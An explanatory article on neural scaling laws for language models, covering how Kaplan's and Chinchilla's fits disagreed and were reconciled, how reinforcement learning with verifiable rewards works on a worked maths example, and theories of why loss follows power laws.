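# Extrapolating neural scaling laws, and whether reinforcement learning can match human learning

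## What is being extrapolated, and what it means to learn like a person

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a neural network's performance to its computation, data or model size. Researchers train a series of smaller models, measure their performance, and fit a curve to estimate how well a larger model should perform before building it. Most of this work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) reviewed more than 50 studies and found that researchers most often varied model size and data size. More recently, developers have put growing amounts of computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model practices a task and is rewarded for success. Forecasters would like to extrapolate the results of this training too, and to know whether it will let machines learn from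 as little experience as people do.

### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A language model is a very large mathematical function with N adjustable numbers, called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and is trained on D tokens. The web text used for the fits in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

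During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. At each position, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many positions and measured in nats. A loss of 6 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 400 for the actual token, and a loss of 3 nats to about 1 in 20. A lower loss is better, but it cannot reach zero because nobody can predict with certainty what a writer will say next.

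Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) spent in training. For a transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share, a simple approximation links it to the other two quantities:

C ≈ 6ND

Passing one token through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Calculating how each parameter should change takes about twice that, or 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 23 billion tokens, that is about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This approximation leaves out the computation that relates each token to the earlier ones in its context. That computation was a small part of the total for the 1,024-token passages that Kaplan and colleagues mostly used, but it grows with the length of the context.

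### Power laws and the cost of a small exponent

The usual form of a scaling law, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it, is

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, A and α are positive constants, and C is compute, model size or data. As C grows, L approaches a floor, the irreducible loss L∞. The part of the loss above the floor follows a power law, so multiplying C by ten always multiplies that part by 10^(−α). Taking logarithms gives log(L − L∞) = log A − α log C, which is a straight line with slope −α. That is why published scaling plots have logarithmic axes, and why extrapolating them looks as easy as extending a straight line. The textbook describes the law as a local empirical model whose slope differs between experimental regimes.

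The exponent α determines how quickly the loss falls with scale. Kaplan and colleagues estimated it at about 0.05 for compute, in a formula without a floor on the loss. With that exponent, halving the loss requires increasing compute by a factor k such that k^(−0.05) = 1/2, so k = 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%.

Researchers plotted such curves well before 2020. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, trained four simple learners to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". They found that accuracy was still rising at a billion words, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of data. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, found power laws in translation, language modelling, image classification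 and speech recognition, with exponents much smaller than the 0.5 or 1 that most theory predicted. Better network designs lowered the error curves without making them steeper.

The table sets some of these exponents beside the one for compute. The last two columns are arithmetic, and assume no floor.

| Case | Input | Exponent α | Fall in error from ten times the input | Input needed to halve the error |
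|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common theoretical prediction | data | 0.5 | 68% | 4 times |
| Image classification (Hestness and colleagues) | data | 0.35 | 55% | 7 times |
| Machine translation (Hestness and colleagues) | data | 0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
| Word-level language models (Hestness and colleagues) | data | 0.066 | 14% | 39,000 times |
| Language models (Kaplan and colleagues) | compute | 0.050 | 11% | 1,000,000 times |

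A floor changes the calculation. Suppose the loss is 3 nats, the floor is 1 nat, and α is still 0.05. To bring the loss down to 1.5, the part above the floor has to fall from 2 to 0.5, a factor of four, which takes 4²⁰, or about a trillion, times the compute. No amount of compute would bring the loss down to 1. In practice the two calculations would use different exponents, because subtracting a floor from the same measurements makes the fitted line steeper, so an exponent means little without the formula it came from.

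Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* uses a published graph to show that cutting the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times as much compute, and concludes that accuracy is extraordinarily insensitive to added resources. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, granted that the law holds over many orders of magnitude but called it "a pretty bad scaling relationship". Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, accepts the diminishing returns but replies that the C in the formula counts abstract work, and that the practical burden also depends on how efficiently real machines do that work. A factor of a million is about twenty doublings, so if efficiency doubled every year, a constant budget would cover it in twenty years. Ord's arithmetic still holds, but any forecast stated in money or years also depends on the pace of efficiency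 gains. Going from 6 nats to 3 makes the right token about twenty times as probable, but we can't tell from the loss alone which tasks a model could then do.

### Learning from checked attempts

In pretraining, a model learns to imitate people by continuing text as they wrote it. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The common form for language models today uses verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, such as comparing the output with a known answer or running a unit test (a small program that tests whether code does what it should). *Tülu 3* (2024) introduced the name. For school maths problems, its training program compared the last number in the model's answer with the stored answer, and gave a fixed reward for a match and nothing otherwise.

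The procedure is easiest to see on a single problem, such as counting the whole numbers from 1 to 99 that are multiples of 3 or 5. The answer is 46. The steps below follow the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The problem and its outcomes are invented.

1. The model writes 16 separate solutions. Each complete attempt is a rollout. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random. Some rollouts add the 33 multiples of 3 to the 19 multiples of 5 and stop at 52. Others subtract the 6 multiples of 15, which that sum counts twice, and reach 46.
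2. A program reads the final answer of each rollout and gives 1 for 46 and 0 for anything else. Say 4 of the 16 are right, a pass rate of 25%.
3. The program compares each reward with the group. It subtracts the group's average (0.25) and divides by the standard deviation (0.43). Each correct rollout scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
4. An update to the parameters makes the tokens of the four correct rollouts more probable and those of the twelve wrong ones less probable. Limits on the size of the change keep the model from lurching after one lucky batch.

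Then the next problems come up. The check looks only at the answer, so a rollout that reached 46 by two errors that cancel would earn the same +1.73 as a sound one. (DeepSeek also gave a reward for laying out the answer in the required format, which the example leaves out.)

DeepSeek ran 10,400 updates, each using 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Over that time, the model's pass rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score.

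The starting figure of 15.6% mattered because the model needs some successes to learn from. If it had solved a problem only once in a hundred attempts, 85% of groups of 16 would have contained no success. Every rollout in such a group has the same reward, so the comparison in step 3 gives the model nothing to learn from. Wolfe, in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, describes the same problem in groups where every rollout is correct. The model improves on problems that it solves some of the time, and in DeepSeek's run those early successes came from pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, compares the difficulty of learning when successes are rare to that of estimating rare events. It adds that the method works only where the output can be checked objectively, and that such checks usually capture a narrow notion of quality.

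### Two kinds of efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little experience or data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Compute efficiency is how little computation it needs to get there. The two can pull apart. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given loss after fewer tokens, but every token costs a larger model more. Take two imaginary models that end at the same loss:

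| | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1 billion | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Large model | 10 billion | 30 billion | 18 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

Compared with the small model, the large one needs less than a third of the data but three times the computation. A developer with plenty of text and few chips would build the small model, while someone training a robot would choose the large one, because each attempt takes time and may break something.

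The number of examples a model has learned from also depends on whether an example is a question or an attempt at one. DeepSeek's 10,400 updates amounted to 1.6 passes through its set of questions, so the 5.3 million attempts covered only about 208,000 different questions, with about 26 attempts at each. A comparison with a student has to count examples the same way for both learners.

### Three ways to match a person

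When people say that a machine learns as well as a human, they may mean any of three things.

People who say reinforcement learning can match human learning may mean that it reaches human performance by the end of training, however much training that takes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero met this standard on AIME problems, at least compared with the average human competitor.

People who say a machine learns like a person may mean that it reached the same ability from as little experience. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did not, since it made millions of attempts on top of its pretraining. The gap is far wider for language. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, estimates that a person is exposed to about 200 million tokens by adulthood, compared with tens to hundreds of trillions for frontier models. A natural objection is that people inherit brains shaped by evolution, and this prior (whatever a learner brings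 to a task before its first example) may have greatly reduced the data they need. If pretraining does for a machine what evolution did for people, it is unfair to count all of it against the machine.

Or they may mean that a machine, once trained, picks up a new task as fast as a person does. The objection is much weaker here, because both learners already have their priors and only examples of the new task are counted. Patel's example is that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. A language model can learn a new task through more training or through in-context learning, in which it adapts to instructions and examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters.

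None of these claims implies the others. A system might need a million times as much data as a person to train, and then master each new job in an afternoon. Its owner would pay for the data once and copy the trained system, so the poor sample efficiency of the initial training would hardly matter for many economic purposes. A system that matched experts in a hundred fields, but needed a million more attempts to learn another, would be much less useful wherever attempts are slow or expensive. The claims also require different evidence. A curve of performance against compute is relevant to the first. The second requires measuring how much experience the machine and the person each had, and the third requires testing the machine on new tasks.

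### The forecaster's question

Someone making a forecast wants to know what a system will be able to do after a given amount of compute, text and practice, and how much experience it will need compared with a person. The forecaster first fits a curve to past pretraining runs and works out how far beyond the largest run the curve can be trusted. That distance, in factors of ten, is the extrapolation range. The next step is to turn the predicted loss into a prediction of task performance, which is what users care about. Reinforcement learning needs separate curves because its results are measured as pass rates or game ratings instead of next-token loss. Researchers fitted such curves to game-playing systems before they fitted them to language models. The forecaster can use these curves to estimate how much compute further practice would take and how much it would improve results. The last step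 is to compare the system with people, first on language and then on games, driving and unfamiliar puzzles. The size of the gap in each area determines how much improvement a proposed method would need to deliver to close it.

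## Fitting a scaling law to language-model training runs

To fit a scaling law, a researcher chooses a set of training runs, tunes each one, counts its parameters and compute, picks a formula, fits the constants in it and estimates how uncertain they are. Two well-known studies followed these steps and disagreed about how to use a larger compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) concluded that most of the extra compute should go into a larger model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate. Their result is usually called the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model they trained to test it.

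| | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, without embeddings | 70 million to over 16 billion parameters |
| Training text | 22 million to 23 billion tokens | 5 to 500 billion tokens |
| Best model size grows as | C^0.73 | C^0.46 to C^0.50 |
| Best number of tokens grows as | C^0.27 | C^0.50 to C^0.54 |
| With ten times the compute | 5.4 times the parameters, 1.9 times the tokens | about 3 times of each |

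Developers acted on the earlier result. They trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, on only 300 billion tokens each. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and it took less compute to run. The comparison settled which study's advice was better at that compute budget, but nobody worked out why the two studies had disagreed until 2024.

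### Choosing the runs

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways. In the training-curve method, they trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, four times at each size, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss. They then fitted a power law to the sizes of those models and found that the best model size grows as C^0.50, where C is compute.

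The equal-compute method fixes a compute budget and varies the model size. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At the smallest, a model with 100 million parameters can train on 10 billion tokens, but one with 400 million parameters can train on only 2.5 billion. The final loss is higher if the model is too small, because it lacks capacity, or too large, because it trains on too little text. For each budget, they fitted a parabola to the final losses plotted against model size and took its lowest point as the best size. A straight line through these points on logarithmic axes showed the best size growing as C^0.49, where C is the compute budget.

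The formula method fits one formula for the loss, in terms of N and D, to the final losses of all these runs. It found that the best model size grows as C^0.46. Only this method predicts a loss directly. The other two give the best model size for a compute budget, so a forecaster who uses them has to fit a second curve to the losses of the best models.

All three methods need runs on both sides of the optimum. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and warned that a narrow range of tokens per parameter may not include the best ratio. The papers that stated how many data points they fitted used between 4 and several hundred, and most used fewer than 50. Only 13 of the 51 papers trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters.

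### Tuning each run

If some runs have poor settings, the curve partly reflects those settings. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. It usually rises from near zero during a warm-up at the start of training, then decays towards the end. Another setting is the batch size, the number of tokens the model processes between updates.

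Kaplan and colleagues used nearly the same settings for every model: batches of about 524,000 tokens, a learning-rate warm-up of 3,000 updates and a decay over 250,000 updates. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced that set-up and then corrected it piece by piece, using over 900 training runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters.

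The warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which for small budgets was at least as long as the best training run. Small models therefore had to train on more text than they should have needed, just to finish the warm-up. As the budget grew from there, the best number of tokens rose slowly, and nearly all the extra compute seemed best used on a larger model. Porian and colleagues fixed this by giving each model as many warm-up tokens as it had parameters.

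The fixed batch size also hurt small models, because the best models for a small compute budget received only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues tried many combinations of batch size and learning rate on models of up to 108 million parameters, then fitted power laws to the best values to choose settings for larger models. Small batches also required more smoothing in the optimiser, the algorithm that turns measured errors into parameter updates. The search took 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than the 1.5 × 10²⁰ used for one of their scaling experiments. In hindsight, they could have found similar settings with less than a tenth of the search's compute.

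The shorter warm-up and the tuning each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest budgets but made almost no difference at the largest. Poorly chosen settings therefore raise the small-budget end of the curve and make it look steeper than it is.

Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected a different cause, the decay of the learning rate. A run planned for 130 billion tokens still has a high learning rate after 10 billion, so its loss at that point is higher than that of a run planned to stop there. Porian and colleagues tested this by matching the decay to the length of each run, and the exponent moved only from 0.60 to 0.57. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) also found little effect in very small models. A researcher who only wants the best split can therefore use a constant learning rate, which roughly halves the compute because one run gives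 a usable loss at many budgets. Someone who wants to forecast the loss still needs the decay, since it lowers the loss substantially, even at larger scales. Pearce and Song point to Hägele and colleagues' method, which uses less compute. It keeps the learning rate constant and adds a short decay before each measurement.

### Counting parameters and compute

A language model's embedding table turns each token in its vocabulary into a list of numbers, and its last layer turns the model's final list of numbers into a probability for every token. Kaplan and colleagues left both out of N and C because, without the embeddings, models with different numbers of layers fell on a single line.

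Looking up a token in a table takes almost no computation, but the last layer has to compute a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and Kaplan's count left that layer out. One of Kaplan's small models had 2 layers of width 128, which hold 12 × 2 × 128² or about 0.4 million parameters. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, its last layer took 50,257 × 128 or about 6.4 million multiplications per token, so the count missed 94% of the model's computation. For a model with 48 layers of width 1,600, it missed only 5%. Because the error shrinks smoothly as models grow, it changes the slope of the fitted line.

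Pearce and Song showed, without training any large models, how much leaving embeddings out of the parameter count can raise the fitted exponent. They used the Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 models across Kaplan's range of sizes, counting only non-embedding parameters. A power law fitted to the results had an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used, although the formula itself implies about 0.5. They then trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and found an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings included and 0.74 without them. When embeddings are excluded, the true relationship is curved on a log-log plot at this scale, so a straight line fitted to part of it has the wrong slope for larger models.

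Porian and colleagues give a fuller account, applying their corrections on two collections of web text. Each row of the table keeps the corrections from the rows above, except that the last row returns to a constant learning rate.

| Set-up | Exponent for best model size, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for best model size, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.84 |
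| Compute of the last layer included | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Decay matched to the length of each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Batch size, learning rate and smoothing tuned by model size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The table starts near 0.86 because Kaplan's raw fit gave 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their batches were too large for small models and corrected for this in their published figure of 0.73. Porian and colleagues got 0.72 when they tuned the optimiser but restored the other two faults.

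Pearce and Song attribute nearly the whole gap between 0.73 and 0.50 to the counting, while Porian and colleagues attribute it partly to the counting and partly to the warm-up. I would give Porian and colleagues' account more weight on this point even if it rested on argument alone, and it also rests on runs about a thousand times larger.

Pearce and Song did not test warm-up, but Porian and colleagues changed it directly, at roughly Kaplan's scale. Both groups found that counting was the largest single cause and that learning-rate decay was not a cause. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later altered Hoffmann's method in several ways and found that its recommendations still held.

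Kaplan's mistakes affected the predicted loss much less. Poor settings made the loss of small models too high, and leaving out the last layer made their compute count too low. Porian and colleagues found that these errors nearly cancelled, so the curve of loss against compute was close to the corrected one.

### Choosing the formula

Kaplan and colleagues combined parameters and data in one formula:

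L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

N_c and D_c are fitted constants. With unlimited data the loss falls as N^(−0.076), and with an unlimited model it falls as roughly D^(−0.1). Like Kaplan's formula for compute, this one has no floor. Hoffmann and colleagues used three terms instead:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, with a limited number of updates.

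Pearce and Song compared exponents for how loss falls with compute. One of Kaplan's fits, which has no floor on the loss, gives 0.057, while Chinchilla's formula gives 0.155 to 0.178 for the part of the loss above its floor. They then simulated losses from the Chinchilla formula at Kaplan's scale and fitted Kaplan's formula to them, leaving out embedding parameters as Kaplan did. This gave exponents of 0.066 to 0.069. They recommend including a floor and counting all the parameters.

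The three-term formula assumes that a shortage of parameters and a shortage of data add to the loss independently. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula in which the two interact, as they did in Kaplan's, and reports smaller errors on most held-out runs. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) dropped the formula and fitted the Chinchilla runs with a small neural network and with kernel regression, a flexible way of smoothing data. Both had almost half the error of the three-term formula on runs left out of the fit. However, they have no constants to interpret, and nothing comparable to a power law determines how they behave beyond the range of the data, which is a serious drawback for forecasting.

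### Deriving the best split

The three-term formula gives the best split directly. A budget of C = 6ND means that D = C/(6N), so the loss depends on N alone:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, then, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Solving for N and D gives

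N_opt = G·(C/6)^a and D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^b

with a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and parameters and tokens grow in step. The number of tokens per parameter also depends on A and B, through G.

The equal-compute method fits a symmetric parabola to the valley, but the same algebra shows that the valley's two sides are equally steep only if α and β are equal. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in such fits. The error from asymmetry alone can be small. With Hoffmann's constants, and model sizes spread evenly on either side of the best one, up to a factor of ten, the parabola overestimates the best size by only a few per cent.

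### Fitting the constants

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants by minimising a Huber loss on the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. This penalty grows with the square of a small error but only in proportion to a large one, which keeps a few odd runs from dominating the fit. Because this kind of search can get stuck in a poor solution, they ran it from 4,500 starting combinations of the constants and kept the best result.

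In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the fit. They recovered data for 245 runs from a chart in the original paper, reading each run's model size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. The colour scale had 256 shades, which limited the accuracy of the loss to about 0.01. They excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were unusually high, and fitted the other 240.

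The published formula did not match these data. Much of the mismatch came from rounding. The paper printed β as 0.28, but comments in its source file gave 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, this difference makes the data term 13% too large. The rest of the mismatch arose because Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the penalty over the runs instead of summing it, which made the penalty so small that the search stopped before it reached the best constants. They later confirmed the error.

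| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 125 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| a, the exponent for best model size | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

The corrected exponent agrees with the estimates from the training-curve and equal-compute methods. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) applied an equal-compute analysis to the recovered data and got exponents of 0.51 for parameters and 0.49 for tokens, though from only seven compute-optimal points.

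### Predicting the loss of a 70-billion-parameter model

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP. The table shows its predicted loss with both sets of constants.

| Term | Original constants, unrounded | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A/N^α | 406.4 / 4,772 = 0.0852 | 482.01 / 5,915 = 0.0815 |
| B/D^β | 410.7 / 2,887 = 0.1423 | 2,085.43 / 27,737 = 0.0752 |
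| Predicted loss | 1.921 nats | 1.974 nats |

The floors differ by 0.12 nats, but the predictions differ by only 0.05 because the original fit has a lower floor but a larger data term. The difference between the floors matters more when estimating what a model with unlimited parameters could do.

The two fits differ much more in the best split between parameters and tokens. For Chinchilla's compute, the corrected constants give 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter, which is close to what Hoffmann and colleagues used. The original constants give 41 billion parameters and 59 tokens per parameter. Rounded to two decimal places, as in the printed paper, they give 93 tokens per parameter.

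Under Kaplan's law, the same compute would have gone to a model with about 820 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.04 nats for that model. The best split between parameters and tokens could reach the same loss with about 15% of the compute. The model's actual loss may be even higher than predicted, since it would have only 0.15 tokens per parameter, and the runs with the fewest tokens per parameter did worse than the formula predicts.

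### Reporting the uncertainty

The bootstrap is a common way to estimate the uncertainty in the fitted constants. The researcher draws a new set of runs at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and refits the formula to it. This is repeated many times; Besiroglu and colleagues did it 4,000 times. The spread of the fitted constants shows how much they depend on which runs happened to be in the data.

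Hoffmann and colleagues had also used a bootstrap, and reported an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent a. The corrected interval is about 0.05 wide, fifty times as wide as theirs. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as theirs would require 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000. They had just over 400. Their interval was too narrow because the search had stopped early here too. Each refit barely moved from its starting point, so all the refits gave nearly the same result.

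The standard errors in the table of constants can also overstate the uncertainty of a forecast. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five excluded runs back, B rose from about 2,100 to 12,500, with a standard error of 62,000, but the exponent a stayed at 0.51. Errors in the constants offset one another, so a forecaster should report the uncertainty of the forecast quantity as well as that of each constant. For a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP, the corrected fit is consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, which means a model of 650 billion to 2 trillion parameters.

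Few papers publish enough for anyone else to check such figures. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 40 described how the models were trained, 28 described how the curve was fitted, 19 included analysis code, and 17 provided the measured scores or the trained models. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or compute. Differences in that counting were the largest source of the disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann. When Li and colleagues fitted their own power laws, choices like these strongly affected the results.

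DeepSeek reported an exponent of 0.578 for best model size on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same dataset. They suspect that DeepSeek's models saw some of the text more than once, but the disagreement remains unexplained.

### Signs of a bad fit

The simplest check is to plot the prediction errors against compute. The errors should scatter around zero at every scale, but with Chinchilla's rounded constants they did not. It also helps to fit the small and large runs separately. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last thirds of their best runs, and the lines differed. This curvature, which they left out of their forecast, suggested that the best models at very large budgets might be even smaller than they forecast.

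If the smallest or largest model has the lowest loss at some compute budget, the true optimum may lie outside the range of sizes tested. Kaplan's data had a less obvious version of this problem, because the best training length at small budgets was close to the length of the warm-up.

Different methods applied to the same runs should also agree. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original formula implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann's other two methods gave about 20. The 2022 paper showed both this discrepancy and a confidence interval far too narrow for the number of runs.

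Porian and colleagues suggest checking the tuning by testing whether the lowest loss at each budget follows a power law with a floor. It did in their tuned runs, and the curve extrapolated well, but it extrapolated poorly in their other runs.

A high R², the share of the variation that a fit explains, is weak evidence that the fit is right. Porian's reproduction of Kaplan's faulty set-up had an exponent that was wrong by more than 0.3. Its R² was still 0.998 on one dataset and 0.999 on the other, as high as in the corrected version. In one of the tests in *Skaling*, the Chinchilla formula had an R² of 0.995, but its error on the most distant held-out runs was three times its error within the fitted range.

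## Testing how far beyond the data a fitted curve holds

All the checks described so far use runs the forecaster already has. A formula can pass them all and still be wrong about a model trained with a thousand times the compute. To trust it that far, the forecaster needs a reason to expect the curve to continue and a record of how similar forecasts turned out.

A scaling curve is straight on logarithmic axes only in its middle part. According to Zhao and Ren's *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), a model with very little data does no better than guessing, so the curve starts flat. The loss then falls as a power law and finally levels off near the irreducible loss. Theories of scaling try to explain the slope of the middle part and what ends it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counted at least three explanations and concluded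 that the causes remained poorly understood.

### Finer resolution of the data

A photograph of a face may have a million pixels, but faces vary in far fewer ways, such as the angle of the head and the direction of the light. The number of independent ways in which the data vary is their intrinsic dimension, d. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that a network is in effect fitting a function over this lower-dimensional surface, or manifold. Suppose it does so by dividing the surface into small regions. The exponent then follows in four steps:

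1. The number of regions grows in proportion to the number of parameters, N.
2. Halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many regions, so the width shrinks as N^(−1/d).
3. If the network uses a straight-line approximation inside each region, its error there grows with the square of the width. Halving the width cuts the error to a quarter.
4. The part of the loss above the floor, or excess loss, grows with the square of that error. It therefore falls as the fourth power of the width, or N^(−4/d).

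Halving the excess loss takes 2³ = 8 times the parameters when d = 12, and 2¹⁰, or about a thousand times, when d = 40. In Zhao and Ren's version of the derivation, the result is only an upper bound on the error, so a real network may do better. For language models, step 4 also requires that the model never give any token a probability close to zero, which is hard to meet with a vocabulary of 50,000.

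Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory on small networks that learned to imitate randomly generated ones, where they could set the dimension d and measure the exponent. They also tested it on image classifiers and GPT-type language models. For text, the implied dimension depends heavily on the scaling formula. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for parameters, which comes from a formula without a floor, implies a dimension of about 53. The corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 implies about 11. The Chinchilla figure is the fairer comparison because the theory concerns the loss above the floor, and the Chinchilla formula includes a floor.

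*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) extended the argument from parameters to data and set out when it applies. The exponent depends on the data in this way only while the developer is increasing the scarce resource. If the dataset stays fixed while an already large model gets wider, the loss approaches the limit set by that dataset, and the remaining gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the width, whatever the data are like. A line fitted to growing models should therefore bend once the dataset stops growing with them.

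*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reported fitted exponents of about 1 for parameters and 0.54 for data in a family of molecular models. These values suggested that the models were large enough and that better data coverage would help more.

### Many skills of unequal frequency

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, and Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, instead assume that a model learns many separate things, some of which come up far more often than others.

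Zhao and Ren give a general version. Rank the skills from the most common to the rarest. The skill at rank r turns up in a training example with probability proportional to r^(−z), and not having it adds an amount proportional to r^(−w) to the loss. Suppose that one example is enough to learn a skill. After D examples, the model has probably met every skill down to the rank whose expected number of appearances is one, and that rank grows as D^(1/z). The excess loss is the total cost of all the rarer skills, which shrinks as the rank to the power −(w − 1). The excess loss therefore falls as

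D^(−(w−1)/z)

If z and w are both 1.5, increasing the data a thousandfold increases the number of skills a hundredfold and cuts the excess loss to a tenth.

If each skill also takes up a fixed number of parameters, and data are plentiful, the excess loss falls as N^(−(w−1)). In the simplest case, the loss added by lacking a skill depends only on how often the skill comes up, so w equals z. A parameter exponent of p then implies a data exponent of p/(1 + p). The corrected Chinchilla constants do not fit this relation, because their parameter exponent of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.26, while the fitted value is 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. If z and w can differ, the model can match both exponents within their errors when z is close to 1, which is about the exponent at which word frequencies fall with rank.

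This theory holds only if the frequencies of the skills follow a power law. If the list of skills is finite, the excess loss eventually falls exponentially with more data, and the curve on logarithmic axes bends downwards.

### Crowded representations

A language model represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width. The vocabulary often has more than 50,000 tokens, but the width is at most a few thousand, so the tokens' directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. They have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) attributes much of the excess loss to the resulting interference.

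When a space of m dimensions contains many more than m directions, the largest squared overlap between any two of them is at least about 1/m. With 50,000 tokens, this minimum is 0.00098 for a width of 1,000 and 0.00048 for a width of 2,000. If this kind of interference causes the excess loss, doubling the width halves that loss, as long as token frequencies are not too uneven.

Liu and colleagues tested this in a small model that compresses a long list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the list. They varied how many features the model represented by changing weight decay, a training setting that controls the size of the parameters. When nearly all the features overlapped, the exponent for width was close to 1 across a wide range of frequency distributions. When few features overlapped, the model left out the rare ones, and the loss behaved as the skills theory predicts.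 They then fitted four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for width. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters N grows roughly as m^2.52, where m is the width, so the exponent of 0.35 for parameters becomes 0.88 for width.

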